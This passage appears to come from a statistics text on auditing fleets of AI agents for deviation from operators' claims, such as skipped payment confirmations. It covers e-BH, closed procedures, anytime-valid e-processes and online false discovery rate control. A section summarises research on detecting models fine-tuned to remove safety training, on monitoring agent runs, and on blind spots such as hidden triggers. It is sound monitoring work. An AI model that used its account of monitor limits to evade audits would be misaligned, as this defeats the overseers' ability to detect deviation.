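A calibrator that puts all its weight on one p-value cutoff does much better if the auditor guesses a good cutoff. Suppose the e-value is 1/0.0003, or about 3,333, when the p-value is at most 0.0003, and zero otherwise. An e-value of 3,333 meets the e-BH threshold once 60 agents have it, so the auditor would accuse every agent with a p-value of 0.0003 or less if there were at least 60. In the fleet with 400 sessions per agent, about 85 agents would qualify. That is the same list as BH's, with a guarantee that holds under any dependence. But if only 59 agents qualified, the auditor would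 accuse nobody, even if the evidence against some of them were overwhelming.

Wang and Ramdas show that BY is equivalent to e-BH with a calibrator that spreads its bet over every possible length of the list, so BY doesn't rely on a guess about that length. Spreading the bet this way is why BY tightens its thresholds by a factor of 9.8 in a fleet of 10,000 agents.

### Ways to regain power

Much of the evidence in an e-value goes unused because e-BH considers only the highest threshold it reaches. With a fleet of 10,000, the thresholds are 200,000, 100,000, 66,667 and so on down to 20. An e-value of 90,000 therefore counts the same as one of 66,667, and anything above 200,000 counts the same as 200,000. If the auditor knows how innocent agents' e-values are distributed, as with a stated skip rate, it can use some of this extra evidence through what Wang and Ramdas call boosting. This multiplies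 every e-value by a factor b, chosen so that an innocent agent's boosted e-value still averages at most 1 after rounding down to the nearest threshold (or to zero if it is below 20).

With 400 sessions per agent, the boosting factor b can be about 1.7. This usually doesn't change the list, because the procedure could accuse agents with 21 skips only if at least 80 agents had 21 or more, and only about 77 do. If the auditor can assume the kind of positive dependence BH requires, b has to meet a weaker condition and can rise to about 8.8. The boosted procedure then accuses agents with 20 or more skips and catches the same 83 deviators as BH. Wang and Ramdas report that factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in simple settings.

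Randomisation doesn't require knowing the distribution. Xu and Ramdas improve e-BH much as they improve BY, by dividing every e-value by the random number U before running the procedure. In the same fleet, agents with 21 skips join the list when U is below about 0.56, and those with 20 skips join when it is below about 0.20.

The auditor can also give some agents more weight than others. The proof for e-BH requires only that the sum of the innocent agents' e-values average at most m, which is a looser condition than each averaging at most 1. Numbers that satisfy this looser condition are called compound e-values. With the weights from the BH example, 5.5 for agents on the new model and 0.5 for the rest, the likelihood ratio needed for a lone accusation would fall to about 36,000 for agents on the new model and rise to 400,000 for those on the old one.

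Compound e-values can also make an audit's result depend less on a random choice, such as how the auditor splits its clean data between training a scoring model and computing reference scores. After each run of an FDR-controlling procedure at level α, the auditor assigns m/(αR) to each of the R accused agents and zero to the others. These are compound e-values because their sum over innocent agents is m/α times the false discovery proportion, so the expected sum is at most m. The auditor can average them over many random splits and apply e-BH once to the averages. Ramdas and Wang prove that every procedure that controls the FDR, including BH where its conditions hold, is e-BH applied to some set of compound e-values.

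### The closure-based improvement

In 2025, statisticians found that e-BH can be improved with no randomisation and no extra information. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, derive the improvement by considering every set of agents that might turn out to be the innocent ones. For each such set S, the auditor averages the e-values of its members. A list is acceptable if, for every S,

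average e-value in S ≥ (share of the list that belongs to S) / α

One of these sets is the set of innocent agents, though the auditor doesn't know which. When S is that set, the share of the list that belongs to S is the false discovery proportion, so the proportion is at most α times an average of innocent agents' e-values. Its expected value is therefore at most α. The procedure, called closed e-BH, accuses the agents on the longest acceptable list, which always includes everyone e-BH would accuse.

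Ramdas and Wang give an example with three e-values, 60, 39 and 11, and a 5% target. The e-BH thresholds are 60, 30 and 20, so e-BH flags two agents. (The book counts only one, but 39 is above the second threshold.) Closed e-BH flags all three because the e-values are high enough whichever agents are innocent. If only one is innocent, a third of the list is false, and the required e-value is 1/3 divided by 0.05, or about 6.7. The lowest e-value is 11. If two are innocent, their e-values must average at least 13.3, and the lowest pair averages 25. If all three are innocent, the required average is 20, and the actual average is 36.7.

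The auditor can accuse an agent with an e-value of 11 alongside the other two, even though an agent tested alone needs 20. If those two agents are certainly guilty, wrongly accusing the third makes the list only one-third false, so the auditor can make that mistake up to 15% of the time and still keep the false discovery rate at 5%. The third agent's operator therefore gets weaker protection than if the agent had been tested alone.

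The improvement grows with the number of agents that deviate. In the fleet with 100 deviators and 400 sessions per agent, closed e-BH would typically add no agents to the list in the table. A set S containing one accused agent and thousands of innocent ones with e-values near zero has a very low average, so the threshold for the weakest accused agent hardly falls. If 5,000 of the 10,000 agents deviated, the threshold would fall by roughly half, much as it does when BH uses Storey's estimate.

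Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to BY, and the resulting procedure, closed BY, is a better choice for auditors who have p-values with unknown dependence. At a 5% target, closed BY made more discoveries than BY on five of six standard datasets and the same number on the sixth. For example, it made 145 discoveries instead of 129 among 4,289 hypotheses, and 648 instead of 617 among 7,128.

Checking every set S is infeasible, since 10,000 agents have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) gives an algorithm for closed e-BH that checks only the worst cases. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of agents, so a fleet of 10,000 could take on the order of a trillion steps, which is slow but feasible.

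### When to stay with BH

BH is the better choice when the auditor has exact p-values from records of fixed length and good reason to think the agents are independent or positively dependent. That includes audits that compare the whole fleet with one set of reference runs. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH will typically not be more powerful than BH if the only e-values are calibrated from p-values. If the only p-values are reciprocals of e-values, the auditor should use the e-values directly.

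*A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) presents closed BH, which never rejects fewer hypotheses than BH and sometimes rejects quite a few more. It remains valid under the positive dependence that BH requires. This disproves Xu and Ramdas's 2024 conjecture that no procedure could reject more hypotheses than BH in some situations without rejecting fewer in others, unless the auditor knew more about the data.

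e-BH is the safer choice when agents may be negatively dependent, for example because they draw work from one queue, or when nobody knows how they depend on one another. It is also the natural choice when records have no fixed length, because an auditor can build e-values that stay valid whenever it stops collecting data.

Errors in the null hypothesis harm both procedures, but not equally. Wang and Ramdas show that if innocent agents' e-values average 1 + ε instead of 1, the limit on the FDR rises only from α to α(1 + ε). But small errors in each session compound over a long record. In the earlier example, where a language model wrongly marks 1% of compliant sessions as skips, the average factor per session rises from 1 to 1.02. Over 200 sessions, an innocent agent's expected e-value becomes 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. At α = 0.05, the limit on the FDR is then above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

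The actual list is better than that figure suggests. With 200 sessions per agent and the same labelling errors, e-BH would accuse about 42 deviators and 11 innocent agents, so about 20% of its accusations would be false, compared with more than 60% for BH. The innocent agents appear to skip 2.98% of sessions. An e-value that bets on a 6% skip rate tends to grow only when the apparent rate is above 3.7%, so most of the innocent agents' e-values shrink as the record grows. Their p-values also shrink, but smaller p-values are stronger evidence against an agent, so by that measure they look increasingly guilty.

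## Optional stopping: deciding when to accuse

The audits so far mostly tested records whose length the auditor had fixed in advance. In practice, logs arrive every day, and the auditor reads them, decides whether the evidence is strong enough to accuse an agent, and waits for more if it isn't. Statisticians call this optional stopping. With ordinary p-values, an auditor who keeps testing as logs arrive can eventually get a significant result against an innocent agent.

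### Testing again and again

The purchasing agent claims to flip a fair coin for each order. If an auditor tests its record once, after 100 orders, and accuses it if the p-value is 0.05 or less, the chance of accusing an innocent agent is at most 5%. If the auditor instead reruns the test after every order and accuses the agent as soon as the p-value is 0.05 or less, the chance of accusing an innocent agent within 100 orders is 22.7%.

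That figure comes from *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, which also gives figures for normally distributed data. The last column below applies those figures to the 9,900 innocent agents in the running example. Testing each agent once would lead to about 495 false accusations.

| Tests, one after each observation | False accusation, fair coin | False accusation, normal data | Innocent agents accused, normal data |
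|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% | 1,920 |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% | 2,460 |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% | 3,170 |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% | 3,700 |

The coin figures are lower because very short records can't reach the 5% level. Even if the first five orders all go to one supplier, the p-value is 0.06.

Medical statisticians faced this problem in clinical trials. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe addressed it mathematically in 1969, and McPherson gave a simpler treatment in 1974. According to James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten tests at the 5% level give a false positive rate of nearly 20%, and that lowering the threshold for each test to 1.07% brings the overall rate back to 5%. This correction requires the auditor to plan the number and timing of the tests. Adding an eleventh test after the planned ten would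 raise the overall rate above 5%.

An auditor who keeps checking a p-value, with no limit on the number of tests, will eventually accuse an innocent agent. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that such continuous peeking leads to rejection with probability one even when the null is true. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. After n orders, an innocent agent's record differs from the claim by some number of standard errors. That number fluctuates as n grows, and its largest swings grow roughly as √(2 ln ln n), which has no upper limit, so they eventually pass any fixed threshold.

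However, the growth is extremely slow. At the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000005, the auditor would typically have to wait for a number of orders thousands of digits long. But at the 5% level, more than a third of innocent agents with normal data fail within 100 tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can't correct this inflated error rate, because it requires p-values that are valid when the auditor uses them.

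### E-processes and Ville's inequality

The auditor can avoid the problem by using a measure of evidence that stays valid whenever the watching stops. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only what the auditor has seen so far. "Stop at the third skip" is a stopping time, but "stop just before the next clean session" is not. An e-process is a running measure of evidence E₁, E₂, E₃, … that is never negative and satisfies, whenever the null is true,

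E[E_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ

In the earlier bet on a 6% skip rate against a claimed 2%, if the agent is innocent, each session multiplies the auditor's stake by at most 1 on average, whatever happened before. The auditor therefore can't make an average profit by choosing when to stop, just as a gambler at a fair table can't by choosing when to leave.

Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false accusations over the whole life of the audit:

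P(E_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

Suppose the auditor stops as soon as the stake reaches 1/α. The stake when the auditor stops is an e-value, and an innocent agent's e-value reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

At α = 5%, the auditor can therefore check the stake after every session, indefinitely, and accuse a lone agent if the stake reaches 20. With the bet on a 6% skip rate, the stake reaches 20 for only about 3.5% of innocent agents whose true rate is 2%. This is below 5% because the stake usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

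An auditor can safely stop an audit and continue it later. Suppose an agent skips confirmation in 9 of 200 sessions, which leaves the stake at about 6.9. The auditor stops, resumes a month later and finds 5 skips in the next 100 sessions. Those 100 sessions multiply the stake by 4.6, bringing it to about 32, which is enough for an accusation. The auditor did not have to plan the second look or correct for the first. A different auditor could also have continued from the stake of 6.9. The auditor can even change the bet, say from 6% to 10%, as long as they set it before seeing the session it applies to.

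The freedom to choose when to stop reduces power somewhat. If the auditor had fixed the record at 200 sessions in advance, 8 skips would have been enough for a p-value of 0.05. For the stake to reach 20 after 200 sessions, there must be 10 skips.

### When other agents' records decide the stopping time

In a fleet, the auditor needs to combine many e-processes. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) studies the natural method, in which the auditor updates every agent's e-process after each round of data and applies e-BH to the current values to get a list of agents. The auditor can stop after any round and accuse the agents on the current list. The stopping rule may depend on the list, for example "stop when it contains 80 agents".

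Such a rule uses records from the whole fleet, which creates a problem that doesn't arise with one agent. An e-process built from agent A's record is valid for stopping rules that use only that record. It may not be valid for rules that also use agent B's record, which may contain information about what A will do next. Wang and colleagues call an e-process local if it is valid for the first kind of rule and global if it is also valid for the second, and stopped e-BH requires global e-processes.

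Their counterexample can be restated with two purchasing agents. Both are innocent and choose between two suppliers using the same list of random coin flips, but B is one order ahead of A, so B's record reveals A's next choice. The auditor bets that A favours the first supplier, so A's stake is multiplied by 1.5 when A picks the first supplier and by 0.5 when A picks the second. After A's first order, the auditor looks at B's record. If A is about to pick the first supplier, the auditor waits for that order. Otherwise the auditor stops at once. The four possible outcomes of A's first two orders are equally likely.

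| A's first order | A's second order | Auditor stops after | Final stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supplier | First supplier | 2 orders | 2.25 |
| First supplier | Second supplier | 1 order | 1.50 |
| Second supplier | First supplier | 2 orders | 0.75 |
| Second supplier | Second supplier | 1 order | 0.50 |

The final stake averages 1.25 even though A did nothing wrong, so it is not an e-value, which can average at most 1 in that case. If the auditor kept betting as long as B's record showed that the next bet would win, the average would be 2.

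The error guarantee for a single accusation would still hold. Ville's inequality covers every moment at once, so A's stake still has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more when the auditor stops. For a fleet, the proof of e-BH needs the stopped stake to average at most 1, and here it does not. The reciprocal of each stopped stake is still a valid p-value, so the auditor is in effect running BH under unknown dependence, where the limit on the FDR in the running example is 48% instead of 5%. The 48% is a worst-case limit, and the counterexample does not show an FDR above its target.

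Real fleets can leak information in the same way. Suppose agents A and B serve the same customers in the same order, with B a day ahead. A customer who confuses B today will probably confuse A tomorrow, so an auditor who reads B's log knows something about A's next session. Lining up the logs by customer instead of date helps, because both agents' sessions with one customer then enter the audit in the same round.

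Wang and colleagues prove that local e-processes of the usual multiplicative kind are global if, given the task in each round, the agents' actions do not depend on anything from earlier rounds. Within a round, the agents' actions may depend on one another in any way, so the result covers identical copies tested on the same tasks. The auditor can choose each task based on earlier results and can look at the next task before deciding whether to stop. Local e-processes are also global if the agents' records are entirely independent. Agents that remember earlier sessions violate the first condition. The auditor then has to check directly that an innocent agent's chance of a skip is at most 2% given everything in the fleet's records so far.

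### Peaks that the auditor can't keep

Under Ville's inequality, the auditor can accuse a single agent whose stake once reached 20, even if the stake has since fallen. With e-BH, the auditor cannot do the same across a fleet. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) shows how more data can then undo an accusation.

With two agents and a 5% target, e-BH accuses one agent if its stake reaches 40, or both if each stake reaches 20. On Monday, A's stake is 30 and B's is 10. By Friday, A's has fallen to 10 and B's has risen to 30, so the auditor can accuse nobody on either day. If the auditor had stopped collecting data on A on Monday but continued with B, both stakes would have been 30 on Friday, and e-BH would have accused both agents. The auditor can legitimately freeze A's stake on Monday if the decision uses only what the auditor knew by then, but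 can't go back to Monday's value after seeing Friday's.

Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed a pair of dependent e-processes for two true nulls and simulated them a million times. When they applied e-BH to the highest value each had reached, the FDR was about 1.08 times its target. The excess is small, and the same method stayed within the target in a more ordinary simulation with 200 correlated tests. It also controls the FDR when all the e-processes are independent. But it has no general guarantee, which matters to an auditor who publishes a new list every week and never withdraws a name. The accumulated list depends on the highest value each agent has reached, while the guarantee for stopped e-BH covers only the list from a single stopping time.

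An adjuster repairs both this problem and the leak between agents. It is an increasing function A that satisfies

∫ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1, integrated from x = 1 to infinity

Applying A to the highest stake so far gives a new e-process that never falls and remains valid whatever other information the auditor uses to decide when to stop. One example is A(x) = √x − 1. Another, which Tavyrikov and colleagues also tested, is (x − 1 − ln x)/(ln x)².

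The adjusters greatly increase the data needed. To accuse 80 agents in a fleet of 10,000, e-BH needs an e-value of 2,500 from each. The original e-process must have reached about 6.3 million with the first adjuster, or about 420,000 with the second. For an agent that skips 6% of sessions, reaching the required e-value would typically take about 590 sessions with the first adjuster or 480 with the second, compared with 290 for the plain e-process. An auditor who can line up the logs properly and publish only once can avoid this increase by using the plain e-process.

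### Which agents to watch more closely

An auditor who can stop at any time can also choose at any time which agents to sample next. Giving every agent the same number of sessions wastes most of the effort, since 99% of the fleet is innocent. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines to play. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2021) splits the task into two parts. The first chooses which agents to sample next, by any rule. The second updates the e-processes of those agents, leaves the rest unchanged and runs e-BH on the whole fleet. The FDR stays within its target under any sampling rule, any stopping rule and any dependence between agents, provided the e-processes are global.

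The guarantee still holds because choosing which agent to test next doesn't make the bet profitable on average. Suppose the auditor picks an innocent agent for another 100 sessions because its first 100 looked suspicious. The stake already includes the first 100, and the next 100 still multiply it by at most 1 on average. The stakes of agents the auditor doesn't pick stay the same.

Dropping agents early can greatly reduce the number of sessions an audit needs. Suppose the auditor can run 4 million sessions on the example fleet, in which the 100 deviators skip confirmation 6% of the time. If every agent gets 400 sessions, e-BH catches about 69 deviators. If the auditor instead starts with 100 sessions per agent and drops every agent with two skips (the number the claim predicts) or fewer, about 3,200 innocent agents and 94 deviators remain. Dividing the other 3 million sessions among them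 gives each about 910 more, and e-BH then catches about 93 deviators. With only 300 more sessions each instead of 910, e-BH catches about 67 deviators, and the audit uses about 2 million sessions in total.

Xu and colleagues also describe a rule that updates after every observation. It calculates an upper confidence bound for each agent, which is the agent's average score so far plus a margin that shrinks as its record grows. It then selects the agent with the highest bound, among those not yet on the list, for the next observation. This favors agents that look bad and agents with few observations.

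P-values need a correction here that e-values don't. With adaptive sampling, one agent's results affect how much data the auditor collects on the next, so the p-values depend on one another even if the agents are independent. To guarantee an FDR of 5% across 10,000 agents, the auditor would have to run BH at about 0.87% if the agents are independent and 0.51% if they are dependent. The p-values would also have to be valid at every stopping time. In simulations by Xu and colleagues with independent agents, e-BH found 95% of the real effects at least as fast as BH, both with equal sampling and with upper confidence bounds.

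An auditor can choose which agents to test, but reading a finished log and entering only the suspicious sessions invalidates any e-process. The operator's claim also has to apply to the kind of session the auditor selects. An agent that skips 2% of confirmations overall may skip 5% with difficult customers, so an auditor who sends it only difficult customers is testing a claim the operator never made. The two-stage audit above also misses an agent that starts misbehaving after its first 100 sessions, so the auditor should keep sampling some of the dropped agents at random.

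### Sequential tests of AI systems

Researchers have applied these ideas to AI systems in several ways. An early example asks whether a language model still behaves like the version that an auditor approved. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to both versions and score each reply between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ and uses this to bet on the next batch. For each prompt, the stake grows by the factor

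(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where b and b′ are the scores of the approved and current versions, φ is the network's output, and ε is the size of change the auditor is willing to tolerate. With ε at zero, the test looks for any change at all.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each. At the 5% level, with up to 2,000 prompts per test, their test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5%. They also ran a version of the test that allows changes within a tolerance. For one model, at two settings, 3 of 24 of these tests raised an alarm although the change was within the estimated tolerance. If the true false positive rate were 5%, three or more false alarms would occur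 about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault. The test can miss changes confined to rare inputs, such as a hidden trigger.

*E-valuator* monitors a single agent run. Its null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. After each step, a verifier scores the run so far, and the method estimates how much more probable the scores are in failed runs than in successful ones. If the estimate were exact, this likelihood ratio would be an e-process, and stopping the run when the ratio reached 1/α would keep the false alarm rate within α, but the method has to learn the ratio from a few hundred labelled runs. It also offers a second threshold, based on the highest ratios that successful runs reached in a separate part of the labelled data.

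The second threshold has more power because agents' runs are short, while Ville's inequality allows for runs that never end. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, the results at a target of 50% were as follows.

| Method | False alarm rate | Failed runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated verifier scores | 61% | 84% |
| *E-valuator*, threshold from successful runs | 48% | 81% |
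| *E-valuator*, threshold 1/α | 21% | 62% |

Ending flagged runs early also saves computation. On a set of mathematics problems, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while using 81% of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Stopping runs based on the verifier's own scores took more than 95% of the tokens to keep the same accuracy.

In an experiment on chess games, which often last more than 50 moves, the false alarm rate with the 1/α threshold exceeded its target when the target was low, because errors in the estimated ratio build up over a long game. This is the weak point for fleet audits, which need low targets and long records. A list of 80 requires an e-value of 2,500, which corresponds to a target of 0.04%.

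Zhou and colleagues consider an auditor who searches for weaknesses by choosing each test case based on the last. They define two competing null hypotheses. The model's null is that the model meets a performance target on every group of inputs that makes up at least, say, 5% of its use. The auditor's null is that the search will settle on a group where the model misses the target within a budget of m test cases. Rejecting the model's null means that the model has a failure mode, and rejecting the auditor's null means that the model has passed this particular audit.

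The model's null covers every sizeable group, so the auditor can pick any of them, which solves the difficult-customer problem. For each case, the auditor bets that performance in the chosen group is below the target. The most powerful version of this test estimates the failure rate as the audit proceeds and spreads its stake over different starting points, since the auditor may need some time to find a group where performance is weak. The second test can't begin until the budget is spent. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test of the auditor's null has more power than its false positive rate.

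One test of the method used a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The target was 83% agreement with human annotators. The system reached 88% overall, but its agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor did not know the categories, yet it sampled the inaccurate ones more often (the correlation between sampling frequency and accuracy was −0.84). In a separate experiment with science questions and a deliberately weakened system, an auditor who already knew the weak spot needed only 15 to 25 cases to detect the problem, while auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the system. Passing an audit is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the auditor is good at finding failures.

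Each of these methods controls error for a single test (one pair of models, one run, or one system with its two opposed nulls), not for a fleet. The stakes from the behaviour-shift test and from the test of the model's null are e-processes, so an auditor could use them in stopped e-BH, as long as no agent's record helps predict another agent's future results. *E-valuator* would first need a likelihood ratio that is still accurate when it reaches 2,500, which a few hundred labelled runs are unlikely to provide.

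## Online control when agents and sessions keep arriving

The running example has a fixed fleet, but many operators launch new agents every day, so the auditor has to decide about each agent before knowing how many will follow. Online FDR control applies to such streams of tests, whether each test concerns an agent, a session or a day's logs.

BH does not work on a stream because it compares p-values with αk/m, and m, the number of tests, keeps growing. The auditor could rerun BH on all agents tested so far whenever a new one arrives, but accusations would then appear and disappear. Suppose one of the first ten agents has a p-value of 0.004 and the others look unremarkable. At a 5% target, BH accuses that agent because 0.004 is below 0.05/10. After 90 more unremarkable agents, the threshold for a lone accusation is 0.0005, so BH no longer accuses the agent, although its record is the same.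 By then the operator may have suspended it. Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, note that rerunning e-BH has the same defect and can reverse a decision more than once.

Running BH separately on each week's new agents doesn't solve the problem either. In a week with no deviators, BH at 5% has up to a 5% chance of accusing at least one innocent agent. If all of a year's deviators arrive in one week, the other 51 weeks could produce an average of two or three lists containing only innocent agents.

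### A budget that accusations refill

The simplest valid method is alpha-spending. The auditor fixes levels α₁, α₂, α₃, … that add up to at most 5%, and accuses agent t if its p-value is at most αₜ. This is the Bonferroni correction with unequal shares, and it controls the familywise error rate however long the stream runs. But because the 5% has to cover an endless stream of tests, the level for each new test soon becomes tiny.

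*α‐investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) increases the auditor's error budget, called wealth, after each accusation. In a standard version with a 5% target, the auditor starts with a wealth of 0.05 and chooses a level αₜ for each test such that αₜ/(1 − αₜ) is no more than the current wealth. The wealth falls by that amount if the test leads to no accusation and rises by 0.05 if it leads to one. If the first test uses a level of 0.01, the wealth afterwards is about 0.04 without an accusation and 0.10 with one.

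Alpha-investing controls the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false accusations divided by the expected number of accusations (plus one, in this version). Foster and Stine acknowledge that this criterion is weaker than the FDR. Suppose half of all audits correctly accuse 99 deviators each, and the other half accuse only one agent each, who is innocent. An audit then makes 50 accusations on average, of which 0.5 are false, so the marginal FDR is about 1% while the FDR is 50%.

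A later procedure, LORD, controls the FDR itself when the p-values are independent. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, improved it to use the levels

αₜ = W₀γₜ + (α − W₀)γ₍ₜ₋τ₁₎ + α × (γ₍ₜ₋τ₂₎ + γ₍ₜ₋τ₃₎ + …)

Here W₀ is the starting wealth, often α/2, and τⱼ is the position in the stream of the jth accused agent. The numbers γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … decrease and add up to at most 1, and the formula includes only accusations already made. Each accusation after the first adds α to the wealth, which the auditor spreads over later tests. With the sequence that Ramdas and colleagues suggest and a 5% target, each of these accusations adds 0.0025 to the level of the next test, but only 0.00018 to the level of the tenth test after it and 0.00002 to that of the hundredth.

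The refills are safe because the levels used so far never add up to more than α times the number of accusations (or α, if there are none). That sum is at least the expected number of innocent agents accused, so dividing it by the number of accusations gives an estimate of the share of accusations that are false, and this estimate never exceeds α. The first refill is smaller because the denominator of the false discovery proportion is 1 whether there are no accusations or one.

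*SAFFRON* (2018) adapts LORD in the way that Storey's method adapts BH. With its parameter λ at 0.5, a test uses none of the error budget if its p-value is 0.5 or less, and twice the normal amount if it is higher. Tests of innocent agents still use the normal amount on average, while tests of most deviators use none. The saving is negligible in a fleet where 99% of agents are innocent.

The usual guarantees for LORD and SAFFRON assume independent p-values, although certain kinds of positive dependence also suffice. Streams often violate these conditions because agents tested around the same time share customers, outages and holidays. In *e-GAI*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) simulated streams of 500 tests in which nearby results were correlated. SAFFRON's FDR rose far above its 5% target. LORD's stayed within the target, but this is not guaranteed under other kinds of dependence.

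### e-LOND

Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, introduced e-LOND, which needs no assumption about dependence. The auditor fixes non-negative numbers γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … that add up to at most 1, and then does the following for each agent t:

1. Count the accusations made so far, R.
2. Set the level αₜ = α × γₜ × (R + 1).
3. Accuse the agent if its e-value is at least 1/αₜ.

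The proof resembles the one for e-BH. Suppose the auditor accuses innocent agent t when R others are already on the list. The list then has at least R + 1 names from that point on, so this agent adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the false discovery proportion. Its e-value eₜ is at least 1/αₜ, which means that αₜeₜ is at least 1. The agent's contribution is therefore at most

αₜeₜ/(R + 1) = αγₜeₜ

The count R cancels. An innocent agent's e-value averages at most 1, so its expected contribution is at most αγₜ, and these expected contributions sum to at most α.

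The same bound holds at every moment in the stream, including when the false discovery proportion is at its highest. Fischer and colleagues use this to show that e-LOND keeps the expected value of that highest proportion at or below α. The auditor can therefore stop at the hundredth accusation, or at any other moment chosen after seeing the results, and the FDR is still at most 5%. A guarantee that holds only at times fixed in advance would not cover a stopping point chosen this way.

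A common choice is γₜ = 6/(π²t²), which adds up to exactly 1. With a 5% target and no earlier accusations, the 1,000th test gets a level of

0.05 × 6/(π² × 1,000²) ≈ 0.00000003

or about 3 in 100 million. After 20 accusations the level is 21 times higher, about 6 in 10 million. The last column below gives the length of record at which a typical deviator reaches the required e-value, if it skips payment confirmation in 6% of sessions instead of the claimed 2%.

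| Test | Earlier accusations | Level | e-value needed | Sessions needed (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.03 | 33 | 130 |
| 100th | 0 | 0.000003 | 330,000 | 480 |
| 1,000th | 0 | 0.00000003 | 33 million | 650 |
| 1,000th | 20 | 0.0000006 | 1.6 million | 530 |
| 10,000th | 80 | 0.00000002 | 41 million | 660 |

An auditor with only p-values can use r-LOND, which is also valid under any dependence but divides the level by up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, or about 7.5 at the 1,000th test. BY makes the same correction in a fixed fleet.

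### When deviators are rare

In a stream where 1% of agents deviate, the auditor tests about 100 agents for each deviator. The significance levels shrink over that stretch, which makes the next accusation less likely. They end up practically zero, and only overwhelming evidence could raise them again, a state researchers call alpha-death. In *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) simulated this for LORD, SAFFRON and a related method, ADDIS, and found that all three lost nearly all their power as anomalies became rare. They report that the share of anomalies in practice is typically less than 1%.

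Much of the loss depends on how the auditor spreads the budget. Suppose the 10,000 agents of the running example arrive in random order, each with 400 recorded sessions. With γₜ = 6/(π²t²), which spends 61% of the budget on the first agent, e-LOND would catch only about 10 of the 100 deviators. If the auditor knows that at most 10,000 agents will arrive and gives each an equal share, γₜ = 1/10,000, the required e-value is 200,000/(R + 1) and e-LOND would catch about 60. That is close to the 69 that e-BH catches when all the records are available, but no budget remains after the 10,000th agent. An auditor who can't name a maximum can use a sequence that falls more slowly. The one that Ramdas and colleagues suggest for LORD gives the 1,000th test about 60 times the level in the table.

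The *e-GAI* framework of Zhang and colleagues sets the levels as the stream unfolds. In its main procedure, e-LORD, the auditor spends a fraction ωₜ of the remaining budget on each test:

αₜ = ωₜ × (remaining budget) × (R + 1)

Each test reduces the budget by αₜ/(R + 1). An accusation adds nothing to the budget, unlike in alpha-investing, but it raises later levels by increasing R + 1. The fraction grows after a run of tests without accusations and shrinks after accusations. With a constant fraction of 1/10,000 and no earlier accusations, the 1,000th test would get a level of about 0.0000045, which is 150 times the e-LOND level in the table.

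e-LORD requires an innocent agent's e-value to average at most 1 whatever the auditor decided about earlier agents, a condition e-LOND doesn't need. Agents that share customers may violate it. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, e-LORD and an adaptive version, e-SAFFRON, kept the FDR at or below 5% and had much higher power than e-LOND. They also tested the methods on half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers, where the anomalies were events such as Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. With a 10% FDR target, e-LORD made 47 discoveries, e-SAFFRON 46 and e-LOND 33, of which 8.5%, 8.7% and 6.1% respectively fell outside the known events.

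These comparisons probably overstate the value of adapting to past decisions. If the auditor fixes the fractions in advance, e-LORD is e-LOND with a different sequence γ. Zhang and colleagues also recommend a starting fraction of about one over the total number of tests, so part of the gain may come from knowing roughly how long the stream will be.

Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, improve e-LOND without adding assumptions. One version passes on ("donates") unused evidence from earlier tests to later ones. It made 16 discoveries within the known events on the taxi data, compared with 8 for e-LOND. A second version, based on the closure idea behind closed e-BH, made 10. It took on the order of an hour for a few thousand tests, while the first took milliseconds. Neither version eliminates alpha-death.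 Before the first accusation, donations can raise a test's level by at most about 5% when the target FDR is 5%.

### Returning to agents not yet accused

Under e-LOND, an agent tested early faces a threshold based on a short list and never gets a second hearing. Fischer and colleagues' online e-BH lets the auditor go back. After each new agent, the auditor finds the largest k for which at least k of the agents so far have e-values of at least

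1/(αγₜk)

where t is each agent's own position in the stream, and accuses all the agents that meet this threshold. The number k can only grow, so no accusation is ever withdrawn, but an agent can join the list long after its test.

For example, suppose the 100th agent has an e-value of 100,000 and the list of accused agents is empty. With γₜ = 6/(π²t²), the agent needs an e-value of 330,000 to be accused alone, so e-LOND never accuses it. Online e-BH accuses it once the list, including this agent, can reach four names, because the threshold is then about 82,000. Online e-BH accuses every agent that e-LOND does and has the same guarantee under any dependence. If the auditor plans for 10,000 agents with equal shares, the final list is the same as e-BH's.

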